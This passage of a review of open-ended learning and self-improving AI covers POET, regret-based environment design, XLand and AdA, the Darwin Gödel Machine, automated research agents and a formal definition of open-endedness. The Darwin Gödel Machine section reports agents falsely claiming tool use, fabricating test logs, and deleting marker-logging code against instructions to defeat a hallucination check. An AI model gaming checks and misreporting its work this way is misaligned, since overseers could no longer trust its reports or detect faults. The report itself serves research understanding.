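With the old obstacle settings, the new, more general measure needed about 82 percent more computation than the hand-designed one to reach the same variety and difficulty. A stricter rule for transfers offset some of this increase. A visiting walker now has to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both immediately and after a training step. With this rule, POET needed only about 80 percent of the original computation.

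Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to measure whether such a system is still producing new challenges. They count the new courses that meet the minimal criterion when tested against every walker produced so far in the run and that the system later solves. This excludes trivial and impossible courses. By this count, the original POET stopped making progress after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000 iterations, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores, though somewhat more slowly from 30,000 onwards. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to learn. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, the observer here is the population of walkers, so a course that counts as novel could still look to a person much like earlier ones.

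They repeated the comparison on 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs. The other methods were two optimisers, each run both directly and with a curriculum that gradually raised the landscape from flat to full height. These methods solved some early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. Since POET had generated and solved all 15 courses, the objection to the earlier comparison applies here too.

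The new terrain did not remove the limit for good, and the reward was still for moving quickly from left to right. Wang and colleagues think a world of obstacle courses will inevitably run out of new landscapes that this robot could physically cross. They attribute this to the domain and call the algorithm "arguably unbounded". That may be right, but testing it would require a domain that never runs out, and building one is the hard part.

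### Choosing problems by regret

A separate group of researchers had a more practical reason to generate problems automatically. They wanted one agent that could cope with situations its developers did not foresee, and they needed varied environments to train it. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gave the approach its name. (Michael Dennis later co-led the 2024 paper on superintelligence with Edward Hughes.) In unsupervised environment design, the developer leaves parts of an environment open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm fills them in to suit the learner. Researchers call each completed version a level.

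The simplest algorithm places the walls at random, but random walls rarely form anything like a maze. Another makes levels on which the learner scores as badly as possible, and it soon learns to wall off the goal completely. Dennis and colleagues proposed choosing levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the learner's own score:

regret = best achievable score − learner's score

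Suppose that reaching the goal earns up to 100 points, less for a longer route, and that failing earns nothing.

| Level | Best achievable score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Room with one detour | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Long labyrinth | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm that minimises the learner's score would rank the last three levels equally. One that maximises regret rules out the impossible level and picks the detour over the labyrinth. Faster solutions earn more, so the easiest level that the learner still fails has the largest regret. If the learner then scores 78 on the detour, regret there falls to 2 and the algorithm picks the labyrinth next. This method doesn't need hand-set thresholds like POET's 50 and 300.

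Dennis and colleagues proved that if the level-maker and the learner reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own behaviour, the learner's worst regret on any level is as small as possible. The learner will then also solve every solvable level, provided that success always brings clearly more reward than failure and that some single way of behaving succeeds on all of them. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees training will reach an equilibrium.

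The theorem also shows why regret alone will not keep a system inventing. Once the learner does nearly as well as possible on every level in a fixed set of possible levels, no level has much regret left, and the level-maker has nothing useful to add.

### Methods built on regret

Nobody knows the best achievable score on an arbitrary level, so each method has to estimate it. PAIRED, introduced by Dennis and colleagues, trains a second agent alongside the learner and uses its best score as the estimate. The level-maker and the second agent are rewarded for the gap between that score and the learner's. Agents trained this way solved an unfamiliar hand-designed labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and a harder maze in 18 percent. Agents trained on levels designed to defeat them solved the labyrinth in 10 percent of trials and never solved the maze, and agents trained on random levels solved neither.

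Prioritized Level Replay (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) generates levels at random rather than training a generator to make them. It stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and has the learner practise on them. ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), adds mutation. It starts with simple levels such as empty rooms, makes small edits to levels that had high regret, and keeps the edited versions that also have high regret. In mazes far larger than the training ones, ACCEL agents succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for Prioritized Level Replay.

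ACCEL also bears on POET's claims, because Parker-Holder and colleagues tested it on the same kind of walker and obstacle course. It trains one generalist instead of a population of specialists, with no transfer between walkers and no reward for novelty. Yet it accumulated more and more levels that passed all three of POET's difficulty thresholds, with well under one percent as much simulated experience as POET. So problems can become steadily harder without a population or a preference for novelty.

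ACCEL's agents were much less impressive at solving such levels. On new levels that passed all three thresholds, they succeeded 12 percent of the time, compared with 1 or 2 percent for the alternatives. Their success rates were low on six levels modelled on ones that POET had solved, although agents from nine of ten training runs solved at least one of them at least once. Parker-Holder and colleagues treat this as a trade-off, in which POET's specialists may solve levels that a generalist cannot, but each may have learned little beyond its own course.

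Later work has been more critical of the estimates used in place of regret. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) collected 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, from ones the agent always failed to ones it always solved, and computed the two most common estimates for each. The estimate based on the best score so far on a level was unrelated to how much the agent could still learn there, and rose slightly with the agent's success rate. The other was weakly related to how much the agent could still learn, but so noisy that it was also high for some levels the agent had already mastered. Both estimates depend on the agent's prediction of its own score, which Rutherford and colleagues suspect is poor because the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Regret itself worked well where they could calculate it exactly.

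Their own method replaces regret with a score of p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent solves the level. A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores zero. Training on the highest-scoring levels beat the regret-based methods in all four test domains. The rule resembles POET's minimal criterion, except that it ranks levels instead of only passing or failing them.

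Generating levels at random and keeping the good ones also gets harder as the environment grows. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) use mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route and the agent must first fetch a key. Levels with a blocked route teach the most but make up a tiny share of random ones, and the replay methods fail in large mazes. Mead and colleagues therefore train a level generator that builds the maze while the agent walks through it, filling in only the parts the agent can see. This makes it easier to tell which choices made the level hard. Combined with a new regret estimate, the method matched or beat earlier ones in small mazes and did much better in large ones.

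The new estimate can give impossible levels a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score of any level the agent has never solved to zero. This precaution is sensible, but it also excludes possible levels that are still too hard for the agent. Minimal criterion coevolution discarded hard mazes in the same way, and Wang and colleagues designed POET partly to avoid this problem.

In all these methods, the novelty comes from the parts of the environment that the developer allows to vary, and the agent is usually rewarded for reaching a goal the developer has specified. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) goes a little further by applying environment design to pairs of a task and a level, so the task can vary as well as the level.

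### XLand and AdA

DeepMind had already varied the task on a far larger scale. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional simulation in which a task consists of a world, a game, and sometimes other players. The world is a landscape of floors and ramps with movable objects, and the game gives each player a goal.

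The generator builds goals from a small vocabulary of relations, such as near, on, seeing and holding, and their negations. These apply to players, floors and objects in three colours and four shapes, and the generator joins them with "and" and "or". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or else to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. Hide and seek needs only one relation per player. The seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is for the opponent not to see it. A player receives a reward of 1 at each time step in which its goal is true and 0 otherwise.

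Stooke and colleagues found that training on a fixed random selection of tasks did not work. They instead generated tasks in response to the agents' performance and trained several generations of agents, each learning partly from the one before. The final agent earned some reward on every evaluation task that people could solve, including versions of capture the flag, which it had never trained on. Earning some reward is a low bar, but agents trained on a single game usually cannot do even that in a different one.

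The successor, AdA, is an agent that learns new rules while it plays. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added "production rules" to XLand. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a purple cube might replace them. Some of the rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several attempts at each task and remembers earlier ones, but its network weights do not change between them.

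The task space contains more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. For the main agent, the team created a pool of 25 billion in advance by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Most tasks in such a pool are too easy or too hard at any given moment, so the team used a version of Prioritized Level Replay. This method kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, trained the agent only on those, and replaced the lowest-scoring task whenever a newly sampled one scored higher. Tasks in the archive became more complex as the agent improved, though the selection rule did not explicitly include complexity. Agents trained this way clearly outperformed agents trained on uniformly sampled tasks.

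On 30 new tasks that people had designed, AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did. The comparison is rough because the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA could not solve a task that people could, which required using one object as a tool to move another. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

Hughes and colleagues use AdA as a leading example of an open-ended system, because a person who watches successive versions of the agent keeps seeing new abilities and can make sense of the order in which they appear. But the novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, so they call AdA open-ended only over that period. They attribute this to the limited richness of the task space and the size of the agent's neural network.

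The Adaptive Agents Team's own experiments fit both explanations. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the extra tasks. Enlarging the network also helped less when the landscapes were simple. The agent ran short of new things to learn after a month, even though the pool was a tiny fraction of the possible tasks. Most of those tasks rearrange the same few shapes, colours and relations, so their number is a poor measure of how much novelty they contain.

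XLand's agents come closer to changing goals than POET's walkers, whose reward never varied. Each XLand task has its own goal, and therefore its own reward, and an algorithm writes the goals. But the agent cannot alter or refuse the goal it is given, and DeepMind's programmers fixed the vocabulary in which every goal is written.

### Worlds learned from video

If hand-written simulators stop producing anything new, researchers could train a neural network to act as the simulator. Such a network, called a world model, predicts what will happen next from the current scene and an action. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that world models could let agents practise more than the original environment allows. They could also include things no programmer had thought of.

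Google DeepMind's Genie, from 2024, learned from videos of platform games without any record of which buttons the players had pressed. Given a single image, it produced a scene that a user could control frame by frame, at a resolution of only 160 by 90 pixels. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generated worlds from a text description at 720p and 24 frames per second, and the company said these worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes. That is about as long as an XLand game but far too short for most of what people spend their time learning.

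DeepMind also placed an existing agent, SIMA, in worlds generated by Genie 3 and instructed it to pursue goals there. This tested whether an agent can act in a generated world. To show that training in such worlds helps, researchers would need to compare agents with and without that training on tasks in an environment that Genie 3 did not generate.

A learned world also lacks XLand's built-in way of checking goals. XLand's program tracks where every object is, so it can check whether a goal has been met and compute the reward exactly. Genie 3 generates images and has no list of goals to check them against, so a person or another model has to set the agent's task in each new world and judge whether the agent has succeeded.

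## AI that designs and improves AI

POET and the methods that followed it generate the learner's problems, but people still design the learner, choosing the layout of its neural network and writing the algorithm that trains it. Jeff Clune, who helped create POET, has proposed automating those jobs too. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes an "AI-generating algorithm", a program that starts from something simple and learns its way to general AI, which he roughly defines as AI at least as smart as people.

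Clune criticises what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as better memory or better ways to explore, and assume that somebody will eventually assemble them. He lists dozens of blocks and says the list is far from complete. Blocks that work well alone can interfere with each other, and the most ambitious combinations when he wrote used roughly six to thirteen. He thought assembling them all might take a dedicated team years, in a project like the Apollo programme, but scientific careers reward small teams that publish often.

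### Clune's three pillars

An AI-generating algorithm would have to learn three things that people now supply.

1. The architecture, meaning how the parts of a neural network connect. By 2019, search programs had already found image-recognition networks that beat hand-designed ones on standard tests.
2. The learning algorithm. Researchers train a network on many different tasks so that it gets better at picking up a new one. DeepMind's AdA, which works out unfamiliar rules without any change to its weights, is a later example.
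3. The training environments, including the reward that defines success in each. Clune considers this the least understood of the three and probably the hardest. POET was his group's first step.

Clune gave several reasons why this route could be faster. Computer vision researchers first programmed systems by hand, then designed the features by hand and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let the program learn everything, which worked best. He expected the design of machine learning itself to follow the same path. He also argued that an algorithm that designs AI can use any amount of computing power, that small teams can start on it immediately, and that the approach can work because evolution has already produced intelligence this way.

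He thought it more likely than not that this path would get there first, but he was highly uncertain and wanted researchers to pursue both paths. He expected hand-designed systems to perform better in the near to middle term. Evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knows which of its ingredients an efficient imitation could leave out.

Evolution's success on Earth is little evidence of how often such a process succeeds, because anyone who asks whether evolution can produce intelligence lives on a planet where it did.

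Clune himself points out another gap, in the third pillar. A program that generates environments needs some measure of which environments are good, and he did not have one. Rewarding environments for producing intelligent learners would require a measure of intelligence, and even a good one would be useless early on, just as an IQ test is useless for choosing between bacteria. He preferred open-ended search, which needs no definition of intelligence. His group's working example at the time was more modest. The researchers chose the task of recognising handwritten digits and trained one network to invent training data for another, which then learned the task four times faster than it did from real images.

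### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models that write code made a different approach possible. A coding agent is a language model plus an ordinary program that gives it tools and instructions and decides, for example, how many attempts to make. Since that program is code, a good enough coding agent can edit it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on this principle at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, with Clune as one of the senior authors.

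The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so their system tries each change and measures the result. "Darwin" refers to its archive of earlier versions. Their main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects that an agent solves by changing the project's code.

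1. Start the archive with one simple agent. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.
2. Choose two parents from the archive, with a preference for agents that score well and have few working offspring.
3. Give a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. The model proposes one general improvement.
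4. Hand the proposal to the parent as a coding task. The parent makes the change in its own code, and the result is a child agent.
5. Test the child on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. If it solves over 40 percent and ranks in the archive's top two, add another 140.
6. Store the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Discard it otherwise, and return to step 2 until the run has produced 80 children.

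The rule in step 2 gives each agent a weight, and its chance of selection is proportional to that weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children, meaning those that can still edit code. Suppose the archive holds three agents: A solves 50 percent of tasks and has four working children, while B solves 40 percent, C solves 20 percent, and neither has any. Their weights are 0.10 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.05 for C, so B is the most likely to be chosen as a parent (65 percent), followed by A (24 percent) and C (11 percent). Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it favors agents with few working children, whether or not those agents differ from the others.

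### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

The best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 percent for the first one. That was comparable to the best open-source agent whose score the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but below the best commercial agents. The improvements were sensible engineering changes that let agents view files by line, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best attempt. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

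On Polyglot, a benchmark of coding tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the tasks used during the search. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same two agents on the full benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, but the evolved one scored about seven points lower on the full one. One would expect such a drop when a search picks the best of many agents by their scores on one small set of tasks, since some of the winners were lucky.

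Zhang and colleagues also disabled parts of the system to see which mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row is the best test of the stepping-stone argument because that version differs from the full system only in pursuing the score greedily. It did worse by 10 and 8 points. The gap is probably not noise, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot varied by only a couple of points, although the other versions have only one result each. The version with no archive did far worse, but it had to build on its latest agent however bad that agent was, which a sensible engineer would avoid.

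The third row shows a version in which the agents got better at coding, but the agent modifying them did not improve. This version still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. More than half of the improvement therefore came from repeatedly modifying and testing agents, and the rest from agents improving their own ability to improve.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the discoveries are general because they transfer to other models and benchmarks. This holds for the SWE-bench agent, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19 to 59.5 percent and doubled the starting score on Polyglot. The claim is weak for the Polyglot agent, which improved two other models by little more than one point each.

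A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred what Zhang and colleagues describe as significant charges for model use.

### What stayed fixed, and a gamed measure

The Darwin Gödel Machine could edit only the program around the language model. The model, the benchmark, how the archive worked and the rule for choosing parents all stayed the same, and people wrote the prompt that asked o1 for improvements. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future systems retrain the model and evolve the tasks as well, and they cite the fixed objective as a departure from "true open-ended processes". The current system is closer to MAP-Elites, since it keeps many stepping stones but uses one measure.

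A side experiment showed that an agent with access to its own measure can raise its score without fixing the problem being measured. Agents sometimes claimed to have used tools they had not used, and one produced a log of passing tests that it had never run. Zhang and colleagues set the system to reduce this behaviour, and scored it with a function that detected false claims using special markers in the logs. Some agents found real remedies. Another removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and received a high score because the function could no longer detect false claims.

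In the main experiment, agents could not alter the benchmark's tests and could raise their scores only by passing more of them. A system that set its own goals would lose this protection unless something outside its control still checked the results.

### Successors

Later systems have relaxed some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes how the search picks parents. It estimates an agent's promise from its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a poor score can therefore rank highly if its descendants do well, which comes closer to measuring whether it is a stepping stone to better agents. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while it works on a task, with no separate evolutionary run.

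The 2026 system Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it and an earlier system, Gödel Agent, with "yielding fully open-ended systems". That seems premature, because people can still decide which changes count as improvements even when a system can rewrite how it makes changes.

Recent figures come from 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement that the Chinese business site Huxiu republished in November from a WeChat account. It reports that AIDE² worked unattended for eight days and found seven improvements to its own tools and instructions, and that ELITE raised a score on the harder SWE-bench Pro from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. Neither changed its language model. In a third system, Self-Rewriting, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights over eight rounds and gained 6.6 percentage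 points on unseen mathematics problems, but smaller models did not benefit or were damaged. These numbers are secondhand and need independent replication.

The survey also covers a study in which checking whether changes helped accounted for 75 to 94 percent of the cost, and simple baselines used about two-thirds fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. If checking makes up most of the cost even when a benchmark can do it automatically, it should be a bigger obstacle when no benchmark exists.

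### Automated research

Scientific research is largely a case of this kind, since no program can score whether a research question is worth asking. Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, first released in 2024, attempts the whole process, from proposing ideas and writing code to running experiments and drafting the paper. The second version no longer needed the human-written code templates that the first relied on. In its best-known test, Sakana gave it a broad topic and chose three of the resulting papers to submit to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers did not know which papers came from the system. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the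 manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, doubt that such acceptances establish much. A developer can cheaply generate and submit many papers, then report only the ones accepted. Peer review is also inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

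In what its designers call a shadow evaluation, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the research questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS 2026 and not yet public. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers supplied the questions and then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

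| Criterion | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both papers were clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the directions they first proposed closely resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, many synthetic or assembled by hand, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

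The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made and never recommended acceptance, so lack of information was not the problem. The agents responded by adding caveats. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's might have helped them return to an abandoned idea, but they would also have needed a way to judge which idea deserved another try.

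Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written the work, may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures. They planned further tests with newer models, which may do better. Their result is compatible with the workshop acceptance, since a system can produce one paper good enough for a workshop and still fail on a demanding question that somebody else has chosen.

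Agents do much better when success is easy to score. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports on agents at Anthropic that worked on the safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving it in 800 cumulative hours. People had set the problem, and Kirgis and colleagues count it among the tasks that a program can score. ASI-Evolve is a Chinese system that searches for better training data, architectures and learning algorithms. Similarly, one of its researchers said in an interview quoted in New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* that humans always propose the initial purpose and core ideas.

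### Who has the ideas inside the laboratories

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and agents rarely did high-level planning (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). In November the company reported that agents' estimated success rate on tasks of four to eight hours had risen from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October, but warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad*, 2026).

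OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the same group described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections by employees of a company with an interest in the answer, but they suggest that people's lead over AI in coming up with ideas is narrowing in at least one area.

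Progress can speed up a good deal before that lead disappears. Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic. The blogger invertedpassion (2026) writes in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that METR found Anthropic's rate of AI progress had roughly doubled since October 2025 and attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI. He cautions that METR had to redact important data and that Anthropic, which was about to go public, benefits from an impression of acceleration. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October, that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

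### Recursive and Sakana AI

The startup Recursive, also known as Recursive Superintelligence, plans to automate AI research first and then other sciences. It launched in May 2026 with $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, with Nvidia and AMD's investment arm among its backers. According to GV, four of its employees had worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine with Clune, one of its founders. According to NDTV, its chief executive, Richard Socher, says recursive self-improvement requires a system to come up with ideas, implement them and validate them without people, and that one AI improving another does not count. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets this standard only in part, because it relied on a prompt and a benchmark that people had written.

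Recursive published its first results in June in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. Its automated system set records on three existing benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model on a fixed computing budget | 0.9372 (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
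| SOL-ExecBench | Make programs for graphics chips run closer to the hardware's limit | 0.699 (limit is 1.0) | 0.754 |

These are useful gains on tasks that other people had already worked hard on. People had been lowering the speedrun record for two years, which made it hard to cut another 2.2 seconds. But Recursive reported the figures itself, and on all three tasks the system optimized a score that people had set, which AI agents were already good at. Kirgis and colleagues list another company, Prime Intellect, whose agents also beat its human baseline on the speedrun through large-scale automated search. The results therefore do not test the distinctive part of Recursive's thesis, a system that finds its own limitations and writes its own benchmarks. In July Recursive signed a $410 million computing agreement with Amazon's cloud business, and Amazon's announcement, *Recursive signs 410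 million multi year collaboration with AWS*, cited the same three benchmarks.

Sakana AI opened its own laboratory for recursive self-improvement in June 2026. The company argues that intelligence evolved under scarcity and that self-improving systems could compete without the enormous computing budgets of the largest companies. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race* describes a roadmap that starts with models built for agent work, moves to automated research and then to agents that write and verify code for their own architectures, and ends with wider access to advanced AI.

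The laboratory began with a longer record than Recursive. The work that predates it includes the Darwin Gödel Machine and The AI Scientist, which was the subject of a paper in *Nature* in March 2026. An earlier project, LLM-Squared, used a language model to invent methods for training other language models, including DiscoPOP, which Sakana AI described as state of the art. In September Schmidhuber joined the company as chief scientific adviser, and at a symposium in October the company announced that it would train its own language models from scratch. The first, a small model provisionally named Sawara Small, will appear in spring 2027 if development goes well, according to Sakana AI (2026).

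## The 2024 argument that superintelligence must be open-ended

In a position paper for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Hughes and colleagues argue that any superintelligence must be open-ended. This is a stronger claim than that of Recursive and Sakana AI, which consider open-ended methods promising. The paper reports no experiments of its own. Its argument rests on a formal definition of open-endedness that some very dull systems also meet.

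### The formal definition

A system produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An observer watches them and keeps a statistical model of what the system does. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer uses the model to predict a later one, artifact T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how bad that prediction is. Artifacts can depend on chance, so the definition uses the average loss, E[ℓ(t, T)].

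The first condition is novelty. For every t and every T later than t, there must be a still later T′ such that:

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that if an observer's knowledge is frozen at any moment, every future artifact is followed at some point by another that the observer would predict even worse. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who reads another research lab's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and contemporary particle physics harder still.

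The second condition is learnability. For every T, and every t and t′ with t < t′ < T:

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here the artifact is fixed, and the observer must predict it better after seeing more artifacts, just as the student who has read the lab's earlier papers can better guess what the next one contains. A system is open-ended for an observer if it meets both conditions. Neither condition involves usefulness, quality or goals.

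Two examples involving televisions show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. The first television displays uniform random noise. An observer gradually learns that every pixel value is equally likely, so the noise is learnable. Hughes and colleagues say the noise stops being novel once the observer has learned this distribution. By their formula, however, it was never novel, because for an observer at any given moment, all future frames are equally hard to predict.

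Somebody keeps using a remote control to switch the second television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the system is not learnable.

No real observer watches forever, so Hughes and colleagues add a time horizon, τ. A system can be open-ended up to τ, or infinitely open-ended if the conditions hold however far τ extends. For example, someone reading Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty would keep finding new articles surprising and earlier ones helpful for later ones until their memory was full. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is, for instance, can't use that article to understand the chain rule. In a narrow field, such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader would run out of new articles before running out of memory.

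### Verdicts on four kinds of system

Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to three well-known systems and to foundation models, with a person as the main observer.

| System | Artifacts | Source of novelty | Source of learnability | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Successive versions of the player during training | Winning moves that professionals would rarely play | People who study its play win more often against it | One game |
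| AdA | Successive versions of the agent | New abilities on unfamiliar tasks | Skills accumulate in an order people can interpret | About a month of training |
| POET | Pairs of obstacle courses and walkers | Mutation produces unforeseen courses | Each mutation is small, so past courses are a good guide | Walkers that can cross every possible terrain |
| Foundation models | Outputs of a model trained on fixed data | None, once the observer has modelled the data | The model itself learned the data, so others can | Not open-ended |

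The first three are open-ended but narrow, and foundation models are general but not open-ended. Hughes and colleagues want to combine the two.

The table counts AlphaGo as open-ended although its designers trained it towards one fixed objective, winning at Go, so the definition does not require a system to abandon fixed objectives or choose its own. However, AlphaGo can meet the definition only over a finite horizon, because Go has a finite number of positions and therefore a best way to play. In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues concede that an oracle who already knew the perfect strategy, and judged each version by its results against that strategy, would never find AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero novel.

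Hughes and colleagues' case against calling foundation models open-ended is weaker. They treat a model trained on fixed data as another noisy television, because it holds no more surprises once an observer has learned its distribution. But this requires an observer who can model the whole training dataset, which no person can do. They accept that a foundation model may therefore seem open-ended to people, but say its limits show in narrow domains, such as planning tasks. Since they also regard people as the most important observers, the difference between AdA and a language model seems to be how long each stays open-ended to a person.

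The 2024 paper allows two other exceptions. Developers periodically retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions with people. A model can also recombine ideas in its context, the text it is currently processing, if something outside the model checks the results. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses the same definition but places current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with language models that have added memory somewhere in between. This describes today's agents better than simply saying they are not open-ended.

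### A dull system that passes

The following test is not in the paper. Take a random walk, a point that starts at zero and at each step moves by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The steps average zero, so the best prediction of any later position is the current one. If the loss is the squared error, the average loss is simply the number of steps still to come:

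E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t

Predicting step 5 from step 2 gives a loss of 3, and predicting it from step 4 gives a loss of 1, so a longer history always helps. Predicting step 9 from step 2 gives a loss of 7, so more distant steps are always harder to predict. The walk meets both conditions on every time horizon for an observer who knows exactly how it works. That observer learns only the point's latest position from a longer history.

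An even duller process also meets the novelty condition. Suppose the point goes halfway back to zero before each random move, so that it always hovers around zero. The average error is 1 one step ahead, 1.25 two steps ahead and about 1.31 three steps ahead. It never reaches 1.34, but it keeps rising, and the condition does not specify how much it has to rise. Requiring the error to eventually exceed any limit would exclude this process but not the random walk.

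Hughes and colleagues' general answer to examples like these is that the observer's choice of loss determines what is interesting. The student in their example ignores a paper's font and studies its method. Likewise, an observer of the walk might care only about the rule that generates the steps. That observer learns the size of a typical step and then finds nothing new, so the walk is not open-ended for them.

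This is consistent, but it means that the observer, not the formulas, separates interesting systems from dull ones. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system, because otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts, invent better ones and call the system open-ended. Yet it is hard to say in advance which features of an unprecedented invention will matter. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, raises this objection to most definitions of open-endedness, which make researchers specify beforehand what to look at even though open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate. Novelty search had the same problem with its descriptions of behaviour.

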